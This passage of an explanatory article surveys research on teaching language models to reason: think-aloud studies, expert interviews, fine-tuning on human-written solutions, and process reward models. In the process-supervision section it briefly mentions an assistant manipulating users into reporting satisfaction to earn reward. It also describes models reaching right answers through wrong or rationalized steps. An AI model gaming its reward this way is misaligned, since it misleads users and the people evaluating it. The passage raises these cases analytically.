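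Of the 6,400 trials, 1,240 contained no relevant speech. Removing those and 213 others, mostly from participants with too many unusable trials, left 4,947. If people tend to go quiet when a problem absorbs them, the remaining data underrepresents the thinking they do at those times.

A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation. If a player starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13 and says "thirteen plus nine", a link runs from that set to 4, 10 and 22. If the player then goes back and subtracts nine from thirteen instead, a second link runs from the starting set to 4, 4 and 10. The graph also records the order of the moves.

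To check the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, taking more than eight hours each on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with them less than they agreed with each other, but it coded all the trials in under two hours for $74. At the researchers' pace, coding them all by hand would have taken 816 hours.

Talking may have made people slightly worse at the game. They solved 49 per cent of the problems, while a control group of 60 people who weren't asked to talk solved 53 per cent of the same problems. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.067), and with such a small control group the study can't rule out that talking hurt performance. Talking did slow people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1 (p = 0.008). The same problems were hard for both groups, which is some evidence that talking didn't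 change how people searched, though people using different methods could also struggle with the same problems. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 94 earlier studies, which found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

The traces show what players tried, which the answers do not. Players solved 59 per cent of the problems that don't need division but only 20 per cent of those that do. According to the graphs, 47 per cent of those who failed a problem that needs division never tried dividing. With only the answers, one could conclude instead that people are bad at dividing. Players also rarely worked backwards from 24, for instance by looking for a 4 and a 6. When they set one such subgoal, they succeeded in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 53 per cent when they set none, though this difference was weaker or not significant when other models did the coding.

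Converting the recordings into graphs loses some of the judgement. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example "There has to be some multiplication here", which doesn't fit any operation in their graphs. A hunch like this can help a player decide where to look, but a model trained on the graphs would miss it.

### Human speech and model text on the same problems

Researchers can also compare think-aloud recordings with language models' chains of thought. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Li, Kargupta and colleagues collected 1,346 spoken traces from Prolific participants on 30 problems that needed no special training. Ten were story problems with definite answers, and the rest asked for a diagnosis or a case analysis. Fifteen language models each wrote one trace per problem, for a total of 450. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored every trace for 28 features,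 such as checking a step or going back to an earlier one, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 features were more common in the model traces. The exceptions included awareness of the situation and of one's own knowledge and abilities. In response to a problem about a friend who is slow to answer texts, a participant talked about why quick replies mattered to them, while a small model called Olmo began by breaking down the situation that "the user described".

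Human and model traces differed most in how they changed when the answer was wrong. Human traces scored 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For the models, the difference was only 0.18. People who got the answer wrong also spent more of the trace commenting on themselves, and some said they were no good at this type of problem. In model traces, the score for checking individual steps fell from 0.79 with right answers to 0.21 with wrong ones. A reader could often guess from a transcript that a person was lost, but would find this harder with a model.

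Some of these differences may have other explanations. Li and colleagues note that speakers leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Ericsson and Simon would predict, so the human traces may understate what people did. Some incoherent recordings may come from paid participants who weren't trying hard. On the open-ended problems, the judge assessed correctness by comparing each answer with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison also used fairly small open models, so it may not hold for the strongest current systems.

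### Interviewing experts step by step

Neither of these studies recruited experts. The usual way to get at an expert's knowledge is *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview methods for finding out what people notice and decide as they work. Clark, Feldon and colleagues (2008), in a handbook chapter called *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the process into five stages:

1. The analyst learns the basics of the job from documents and observation, and picks the experts.
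2. The analyst works out what kinds of knowledge the task involves and how to represent them, for example as a sequence of steps or a decision tree.
3. The analyst questions the experts in detail. For each step, this can mean asking what prompts it, what the alternatives are and how the expert chooses among them.
4. The analyst codes the answers, returns them to the experts for correction and compares what different experts said.
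5. The analyst turns the result into something usable, such as a training course or a set of if-then rules for a computer.

The third stage involves asking for reasons, which Ericsson and Simon warned about. The fourth stage can expose some invented reasons, but not a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

People often say that experts leave out about 70 per cent of what they do when they describe it. One source for this figure is *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), a small study in which ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery. Four described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids to hand, and one went through a cognitive task analysis interview. An eleventh surgeon approved the protocol from that interview. Measured against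 the protocol, the surgeons who described the procedure from memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps.

So the figure covers only decisions in one operation, and completeness was judged against what the interview method itself produced. Anything the interviewed surgeon also failed to mention doesn't count as an omission, which would make the figure too low. If another surgeon left out a step because they do the operation differently, the figure is too high. The study doesn't support the general claim that experts can't express 70 per cent of what they know. If anything, it suggests that experts can express the missing decisions, because another surgeon could state them once an interviewer asked.

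### Inferring guidance from what experts do

Developers could also skip the interview and look for patterns in experts' work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in maths tutoring for children in the first five school grades. The material came from earlier research that had collected 700 short conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Each conversation has one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

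The same research had used cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors to produce three-step guidance: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. In other versions, they asked it to write the guidance without any conversations, or with the conversations but in exactly three steps.

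They tested each set of guidance twice. First, GPT-4o used it to write replies to 122 new mistakes. Then people with no maths tutoring experience read the guidance and three worked examples, and wrote five replies each. Of the 500 people recruited, 456 remained after exclusions, with 85 to 99 in each group. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

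| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance | Novices' distance below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From a model without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From a model with conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From a model with conversations, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guidance in the last row scored 0.25 points higher than the experts' own when the model used it (p = 0.004) and 0.52 points higher when novices did (p < 0.01). With the three-step limit added, it had no significant advantage in either test. The main results of the first test held when Grok did the scoring and when two newer Claude models did the whole procedure. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' guidance scored higher.

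Cho and colleagues read this as support for Polanyi, but the replies improved mainly in warmth. Novices with the inferred guidance scored 0.82 points higher on caring than those with the experts' guidance, and the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness. One of the inferred steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which an expert would have no trouble saying. The interview guidance also mentions encouragement, but as one of ten possible strategies, so novices could easily overlook it.

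GPT-4o rated replies based on general tips from two university teaching websites about as highly overall as replies based on the inferred guidance. The replies based on the inferred guidance scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, which suggests that the conversations added something specific to maths.

The scoring is another weakness. GPT-4o scored the replies it had written with the inferred guidance 0.68 points higher than the experts' real replies, which could mean that it tutors better than they do or that it scores its own style higher. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings matched the model's fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The study covers only one subject, and no pupil saw the replies, so it can't show whether any of the guidance helps children learn.

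## Training models on experts' written reasoning

The simplest way to use what experts can say about their thinking is to have them write it down and fine-tune a model on the text. A team at NVIDIA tried this with former competitors in competition mathematics, and the results were much worse than the team had hoped.

### Fifty problems, written four times

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, took 50 problems from an online forum and asked volunteers to solve them. The volunteers had all competed in mathematics and were now students, professors or engineers. Du and colleagues asked them to document their thinking in great detail, and not to imitate the style of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The solutions then went through three rounds of revision,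 which gave four versions:

1. The first explained each solution in more depth than a textbook usually does.
2. The second had marked phases. The writer restated the problem, tried a straightforward approach, hit an obstacle under the heading "But wait...", and tried another approach.
3. The third added special cases and simplified versions of the problem near the start, as a teacher might with a struggling pupil.
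4. The fourth put the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them. People who have finished a geometry problem tend to announce that a triangle is equilateral and then show why. In the new order, the writer finds that angles A and B are equal, then B and C, and only then draws the conclusion.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that has only been pre-trained, on each version. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 50 solutions to the same problems by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They tested each model on 256 problems from two American competitions, with 64 attempts per problem. They scored each model on the average accuracy of a single attempt and on how often the most common of its 64 answers to a problem was right.

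| Model and training text | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, human solutions, version 1 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Base model, human solutions, version 2 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Base model, human solutions, version 3 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Base model, human solutions, version 4 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Base model, 50 traces from the reasoning model | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Base model, no fine-tuning, 20 of those traces in its prompt | 5.4% | 13.3% |
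| Larger mathematics model (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct) | 11.7% | 16.1% |

After training on the human solutions, the base model performed about as well as it had with only some examples in its prompt. By majority vote, it solved 39 of 256 problems after training on the best human version and 86 after training on the model-written traces. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the four human versions, which ranged from 28 to 39 correct answers, could be. Adding explicit false starts therefore brought no visible benefit, but the results don't show that it did harm.

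Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. One is that people write up a solution after they have found it, so the text is a reconstruction. They designed the fourth version to fix this, but it did no better. That is weak evidence against the explanation, because the rearranged text was still a reconstruction. When the volunteers wrote down an obstacle under "But wait...", they already knew which approach would work.

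The other suggested reason is uneven style, since several people wrote the solutions and a single model wrote all the traces. To test something close to this, Du and colleagues had a language model edit the fourth version in two ways. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.5 per cent to 7.8 per cent with one edit and 10.0 per cent with the other. This fits the idea that consistency helps, but both results still fell short of the larger mathematics model. The editing also changed more than the style. Du and colleagues told the model to keep the original text and insert checks, yet one of the edited sets was less than half as long as the original.

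The experiment can't separate the effects of human authorship, mixed authorship and unfamiliar wording. QwQ is from the same family as the model being trained, so its traces were probably more like text to which the base model already assigned high probability. Traces that ended in a wrong answer taught the model just as well, and so did traces without their most common phrases, such as "but wait", so neither correct answers nor phrases of doubt explain why QwQ's traces were useful.

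Fifty solutions by a mixed group of volunteers are also a small sample of how people could write out their reasoning. Du and colleagues remain optimistic that carefully curated human solutions could work, and they have released all four versions for others to try.

### Spoken solutions, expanded by a model

An earlier and smaller study, *REL* (Simonds and Lau, 2024), had a more encouraging result. The solver talked through each problem while software transcribed the speech. Simonds and Lau refer to graduate-level mathematics students, but a footnote identifies the annotator as the first author, so the data came largely from one person and would have had a more even style.

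The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. One transcript, about a frog jumping along a row of lily pads, includes thoughts that an official solution would leave out. The solver takes the question to mean there are only three pads, notices that this makes no sense, says it looks like a Markov chain problem, and wonders whether there is an easier way.

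The raw transcripts were too thin to train on because the solver often struggled to put implicit steps into words. Simonds and Lau told two language models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, to add brainstorming and checks to the transcripts but keep the solver's general route. When the solver had gone wrong, the models kept the flawed attempt, added a sentence admitting the mistake, and continued with reasoning from the official solution. A person then edited the result, mainly because the models' self-checks were superficial.

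In early tests, training a model on people's algebra mistakes caused it to make errors in calculations it had previously got right. The finished text therefore keeps the solver's failed approaches but leaves out the calculation errors.

After fine-tuning on 100 of these worked solutions, GPT-4o mini answered 18.9 per cent of test problems correctly, up from 6.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on 1,000 standard AIME solutions gave 5.6 per cent. The test was small. Simonds and Lau describe it as three runs on the 30 problems of the 2024 examination, so the two fine-tuned models gave 17 and 5 correct answers out of 90, respectively. Elsewhere they say the comparison used problems from 2023 and earlier, the same years as the training data, but the percentages are consistent with 90 attempts.

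It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the human. Some of the text's habits may have come from o1-mini, which is itself a reasoning model. Simonds and Lau report that language models prompted to reflect and backtrack without a human transcript did so only superficially, but they give no score for a model trained on such text. Longer answers may also explain part of the gain. The model trained on worked solutions wrote 2,152 tokens per answer, compared with 826 before training, while the one trained on official solutions wrote shorter answers than before.

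The trained models tried a simpler version of the problem, or plain trial and error, only if the human examples had shown it, which is the best sign of a human contribution. Simonds and Lau then had the fine-tuned GPT-4o write further solutions, with a second model giving hints when it went wrong. If two rounds of hints failed, the second model supplied the correct solution, and GPT-4o had to work it in as if it had discovered it. Training on these solutions raised GPT-4o's score from 22.2 to 27.8 per cent over several rounds. Its answers seemed to contain more checking but no new strategies, though this is an impression from reading the outputs, not a count.

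### The reasons in medical case reports

Doctors already publish some of the reasoning that these teams had to commission. A case report describes one patient, usually with a rare or puzzling disease, and often explains why the authors ruled out other diagnoses. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 98,994 open-access reports and kept those that contain the word "differential". A language model split each report into the patient's details, a list of the authors' reasons and the final diagnosis. Further filtering left 14,489 cases, including 13,092 for training. Four physicians checked 100 cases and found the reasons relevant and faithful to the report in 93 per cent of them.

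A list of reasons doesn't read like a chain of thought, so a model had to join the items into continuous text without adding information. For this step, Wu and colleagues used the model they were about to train. A stronger model might have added knowledge that wasn't in the list.

They trained three small models and tested them on 897 new cases and on 302 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences, which were not in the training data. MedReason-8B had already been trained on medical reasoning written by other models. The table gives each figure before and after fine-tuning.

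| Model | Correct on first try | Clinicians' reasons mentioned | Correct on first try, journal conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% → 27.8% | 45.1% → 48.5% | 7.0% → 16.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.4% → 24.9% | 32.4% → 48.6% | 7.0% → 12.9% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% → 30.3% | 40.7% → 52.2% | 16.9% → 17.9% |

Two of the models improved a lot, but it isn't clear that the reasons caused the gains. Wu and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training, not with one trained on the same cases and diagnoses without the reasons. Some of the improvement could come from learning which diseases tend to appear in case reports. Llama's accuracy rose by almost 12 points, while the share of clinicians' reasons that it mentioned hardly changed.

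An example from the test set shows how a model can learn the form of the reasoning without all of its substance. A patient with Wilson disease developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The untrained Llama attributed the psychosis to the transplant. The trained one ruled out the same three alternatives as the doctors and gave their diagnosis, schizophrenia. But it also dismissed rejection of the new liver because levels of tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, were low, even though low levels would make rejection more likely.

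Case reports have the same defect as the competition solutions, since their authors know the diagnosis when they write. Each training case also presents the patient's details all at once, whereas a doctor orders a test, sees the result and revises the list of possible diagnoses. This data differs from that of Du and colleagues in its size, and also because the model being trained wrote the final wording.

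### Filling in the steps that experts skip

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) based a method on the fact that expert solutions skip steps a trained reader can supply, such as the proof that a certain angle is acute. They call these gaps didactic shortcuts. A model that imitates them learns to skip steps it needs. In their tests, fine-tuning directly on expert solutions left a model worse than it was before.

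Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) first expands the expert's solution and then trains on the expansion. It uses one model in three roles, including a student that receives only the problem and a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that also receives the expert's solution. The teacher's prompt instructs it to reason as if it were solving the problem for the first time, derive every intermediate result from scratch, and never cite the solution. In one dataset, the expanded solutions are about four times as long as the originals.

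This didn't work well with reasoning models, because the teacher kept mentioning the solution it had been given and corrected itself less than usual. So Mendes and colleagues let the student write one token at a time while the teacher checks each one. If the teacher gives the token a probability of at least 0.8, it stays; otherwise the teacher chooses a replacement. The trace then keeps much of the student's style while following the expert's steps. They stop after 256 tokens, since a complete trace could run to tens of thousands.

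The expansion creates a new problem. A teacher that knows where a calculation must end up can force it to end there, and in one trace the model simply ignores the irrational part of a result to reach the correct answer. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalization shortcut. To discourage it, they use a third copy of the model, the negative reference. It sees the problem and a bare list of the numbers and expressions in the expert's solution, without the argument that connects them, so it tends to jump from one result to the next. Training pulls the student towards the teacher and pushes it slightly away from the negative reference:

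loss = Σ [ D(student ‖ teacher) − γ · D(student ‖ negative reference) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of the expanded solution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The constant γ sets the strength of the push, and Mendes and colleagues chose 0.1.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a derivation and one that states the result outright. The teacher gives each a probability of 50 per cent, while the negative reference gives the derivation 10 per cent and the result 90. The loss is then lowest when the student gives the derivation about 56 per cent. If the negative reference were also split evenly, the loss would be lowest at 50 per cent. The effect on any one token is mild, and it appears only where knowing the results without the argument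 changes what the model would write.

Mendes and colleagues built two mathematics datasets, each with fewer than 1,000 problems. One paired solutions from a community website with 417 AIME problems that the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had failed 32 times in a row. After training the student, they counted how many new problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Test | At least one of 128 attempts right | Single attempt |
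|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 51.7% → 63.3% | 9.8% → 8.8% |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 41.0% → 46.0% | 4.1% → 4.3% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 33.5% → 37.8% | 6.8% → 6.4% |

The trained model could solve more problems given many tries, but its typical attempt was no better. This improvement is useful when answers can be checked automatically, but does little for someone who needs a single reliable answer.

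The evidence for the contrastive term is thin. On BeyondAIME, training towards the teacher alone gave 44 per cent, and adding the contrastive term, which pushes the student away from the negative reference, gave 46, a difference of two problems. A more telling result came from training towards the negative reference, which gave 38 per cent, less than the student scored without training. This suggests that imitating leaps between results does some harm. The method also needs a capable student. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, gained nothing.

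The second dataset had 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. Proofs have no final number for a program to check, so the usual reinforcement learning on answers can't use them. After training on these proofs, two versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 solved about as many problems within 128 attempts as the untrained versions did with twice as many tokens per attempt. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the directness of expert solutions. If they are right, the models learned to search less rather than to search the way an expert does.

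### Guessing the thoughts behind ordinary text

DAIL needs a problem and an expert's solution. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary web pages. It treats a text X as the compressed result of a thought process Z that nobody recorded. Standard pre-training teaches a model the probability of the text alone, p(X), whereas this method trains on the thought and the text together, p(Z, X), and so needs a source for Z.

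The researchers cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning that could lead from the preceding text to each chunk. For example, where a statistics page tells readers to centre their data, the inferred thought explains what goes wrong if they don't. In training, the thought has an equal chance of coming before or after its chunk. Placing it before teaches the model to think before writing, and placing it after teaches the model to guess the thought behind a text.

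Ruan and colleagues continued the training of a small model, TinyLlama, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. They tested it on the MATH collection of competition problems:

- Repeating the original text gave 5.7 per cent.
- Using the same total amount of text without repetition gave 11.2 per cent.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, with reasoning steps written in, gave 19.4 per cent.
- The original text with inferred thoughts gave 25.4 per cent.

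GPT-4o mini is far stronger than TinyLlama, so much of the gain over plain text may come from distillation, in which one model learns from another's writing. But the paraphrases had the same advantage and still did worse. Keeping each thought beside its own text also mattered. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks, the score fell to 22.4 per cent on MATH, and from 33.6 to 20.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

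They also tried to reduce the dependence on a stronger model. After a first round of training on GPT-4o mini's thoughts, the small model wrote four candidate thoughts for each chunk of new text and gave each a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator is high if the thought is plausible in its context and makes the text that follows easy to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model would write this thought after seeing the text, so dividing by it offsets the model's tendency to produce some thoughts more often than others. The program picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the next model trains on the chosen thoughts. Scores on MATH improved over three such rounds.

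This weight doesn't depend on what the writer was thinking. A writer may have spent a week on a wrong approach, but if the page doesn't mention it, a model can at best guess at a typical detour. The inferred thoughts that Ruan and colleagues print supply background and missing steps in clean order, much like a fuller finished solution, and include no such guesses. Ruan and colleagues call GPT-4o mini's thoughts a proxy for the human ones.

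DAIL also uses invented reasoning, and its prompt explicitly tells the teacher to act as if it had never seen the solution. The trace has to follow the expert's method, so it preserves the expert's choice of approach, but the model supplies the reasons for that choice. Invented reasoning can still be good training data. One could check how closely it matches the original by running these methods on problems where a record of the search exists, such as the Polymath discussions, but neither team did this.

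### Proofs that have to show where ideas come from

Timothy Gowers proposes a third option, which is to have people write down a way someone could have found a proof, whether or not anyone found it that way. His post *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, published on Gowers's Weblog on 22 September 2025, argues that mathematical AI is held back less by a shortage of data than by the wrong kind of data. In his view, a model that imitates published proofs will, when stuck, introduce a mathematical object without explaining where it came from, along with a confident but false argument. He expected such models to stall before reaching research-level problems. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he has since called OpenAI's solutions to ten problems extraordinarily impressive.

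Gowers gives four reasons against asking mathematicians for stream-of-consciousness accounts of how they found their proofs. People forget within seconds where an idea came from, as they forget a dream. Ideas that seem obvious to some people don't to others. Contributors would disagree about what "motivated" means, so the collection would be a jumble. And an account might include too much about the person and too little about why the proof was possible to find. The first reason is similar to what psychologists found about reports given after a delay, and the third is close to the uneven style that Du and colleagues blamed.

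He instead wants a *structured motivated proof*, which starts from a problem and proceeds by permitted moves from one "proof-discovery state" to the next. Each state includes the lines proved so far, the results found along the way, and the question now in focus, with its hypotheses and target. It also includes the questions the solver has asked and how they are related, for instance that one is a special case of another, or that a positive answer to one would give a counterexample to another.

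Some moves are ordinary logical deductions. Gowers describes three others:

- The solver can bring in a known theorem, if it is an obvious one to think of in the context. His rule of thumb is that it should be among the first things ChatGPT suggests when given a prompt that doesn't cheat. When he asked how to show that a function takes the value 1 somewhere, the intermediate value theorem was its second suggestion.
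- If the goal is to find an object with some property, the solver can try one that is already in the state, or an extreme case such as the smallest. Otherwise the solver can leave the object blank, carry on with the proof, and note which properties would help.
- The solver can ask a related question, by dropping a hypothesis or looking at a special case.

Frieder and colleagues arrive at the set in Cantor's theorem by leaving an object blank. The restriction on objects comes from an earlier note in the project, *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022). Gowers writes that using a term that is in no sense present in the problem is a clear case of pulling a rabbit out of a hat. He hoped to find a finite set of move types that would generate every proof people would call motivated.

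The software is meant to enforce this by not letting users type in mathematics. They can select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. A user who already knows which polynomial works can't enter it, and has to build it through moves that lead to it. Gowers hopes people will treat this as a game, perhaps with prizes for proofs whose central idea looks like magic.

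The test for what is obvious is a weak point because, as language models improve, their first suggestions will include ideas that few people would have had, and the software would let these through. Gowers foresees such cases and plans to pay moderators to check the entries. Like other motivated proofs, the entries could also leave out failed guesses, since a contributor who knows the proof can choose moves that lead straight to it. But readers could inspect the reasons for the steps, which they cannot do with a mathematician's memory.

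The initial target is about 1,000 entries by September 2027, which Gowers calls quite ambitious. He had aimed to have the interface ready by the end of 2025. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, a talk in Cambridge on 31 March, Gowers (2026) presented a working prototype built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group. He described it as very preliminary and missing many features it would need, so there was not yet a collection of such proofs to train a model on.

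## Judging each step: process supervision

Checking a step of a solution usually takes less effort than writing a whole solution for a model to learn from, so researchers have had language models write the solutions and asked people only to mark which steps are good. Developers mostly use these labels to train a second model, a *process reward model*, which can score the steps of solutions that no person has read.

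Outcome supervision uses an *outcome reward model*, which takes a problem and a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right (*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, 2024). Its training data is easy to produce, because a program can sample thousands of solutions and compare their answers with the answer key. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, which the answer key doesn't show.

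Developers use both kinds of reward model in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on the school word problems in GSM8K. In one version, they showed a model five worked examples, had it attempt the training problems, and fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the written solutions that come with the problems, which they counted as process supervision because a written solution gives the model every step to imitate.

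For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. People then looked for wrong steps in the chosen solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
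| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on each step, but more of them came from bad reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day, changes his mask twice each time, and needs masks for two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

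The figures for wrong steps are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent in the first row falls to 7.9 per cent if both raters must see an error, and rises to 31.7 per cent if one rater is enough.

To label training data for the process reward model, annotators compared model-written solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Because the set was small, Uesato and colleagues initialized the process reward model with the outcome reward model's parameters, so the last row of the table reflects both outcome and process feedback.

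The outcome reward model judged steps fairly well, although it was trained on outcome labels. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that the result may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

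### Eight hundred thousand labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH collection, and people labelled the steps. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

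The instructions defined three labels:

- A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to check.
- A *positive* step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is *negative*.

Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of solving the problem. They stopped at the first step they marked negative, a rule Lightman and colleagues chose partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Under this rule, step labels add no information to outcome feedback when a solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is incorrect.

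The team mostly chose solutions for labelling that ended in a wrong answer but scored highly with the current process reward model, because each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. It then retrained the model and repeated the process, ten times in all. As a result, only 14 per cent of the labelled solutions end correctly, although 73 per cent of the labelled steps are correct. In a later simulation, labels on solutions chosen in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

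A process reward model trains in much the same way as any language model. After the last token of each step it predicts the label as if it were the next token, and training reduces

loss = − Σ log p(label of step t | problem, steps 1 to t)

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues scored each one by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, so this method slightly favours short solutions.

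For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. In the 2024 conference version of Lightman and colleagues' paper, the process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4 per cent, and a majority vote for 69.6 per cent. The order was the same on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, at 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent respectively.

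These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the kind of feedback was not the only difference. To isolate the effect of feedback, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. The gap was small with few solutions, and they think this explains why Uesato and colleagues had seen little difference in final answers.

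"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the advantage of process supervision to the difficulty of tracing a failure to its cause. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told only that an attempt failed, and more from being shown where it went wrong.

The reward model still misses subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. One solution counted five ways for this to happen out of 30 and got 1/6, and the reward model accepted the count. There are actually ten ways, because Bob has two balls of whatever colour Alice moved and can return either one, so the probability is 1/3.

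Another example shows that a reward model has to do little of the problem solving in this set-up. One trigonometry problem requires a series of identities in an order that is hard to guess, and GPT-4 solved it in about one attempt in a thousand. About two of 1,860 attempts would therefore be correct. The reward model recognised a correct one, which takes skill in checking, but GPT-4 found the right identities through repeated sampling.

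### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step can be correct without being a good idea. It is *valid* if what it states is true or follows from what came before, and it has *promise* if continuing from it is likely to lead to a solution. If the task is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the opening step 13 + 9 = 22 is valid but has no promise, while 13 − 9 = 4 is valid and has promise.

PRM800K's neutral label partly captures this difference. Lightman and colleagues say it also covers suggestions that are poor but technically valid. Progress mattered early in the project, when labellers built solutions one step at a time by choosing among the model's suggestions. Some of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. The team soon switched to labelling complete solutions.

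The distinction between neutral and positive steps hardly affects the final scores. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, and counting them as negative would have lowered the result from 78.2 to 77.4 per cent, a difference of four problems. This is to be expected when choosing among complete solutions, because if a solution reaches the end by valid steps, it doesn't matter that one of them looked like a detour. Whether a step looks promising matters when a solver is still deciding what to do next.

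Automatic labels usually measure promise. *MM-PRM* describes the best-known method, Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model continues several times from the end of a step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's value:

value of a step = continuations that reach the right answer / N

*MM-PRM* (2025) is one of a family of methods that organise the continuations as a tree search, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the statistics of its own searches.

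Suppose a model tries eight times to finish the make-24 problem from each of two first steps. After 13 − 9 = 4, five attempts reach 24, so the step scores 5 of 8. After 13 + 9 = 22, none does, so the step scores 0 of 8 even though its arithmetic is correct. These counts are invented, but no valid continuation from the second step can reach 24.

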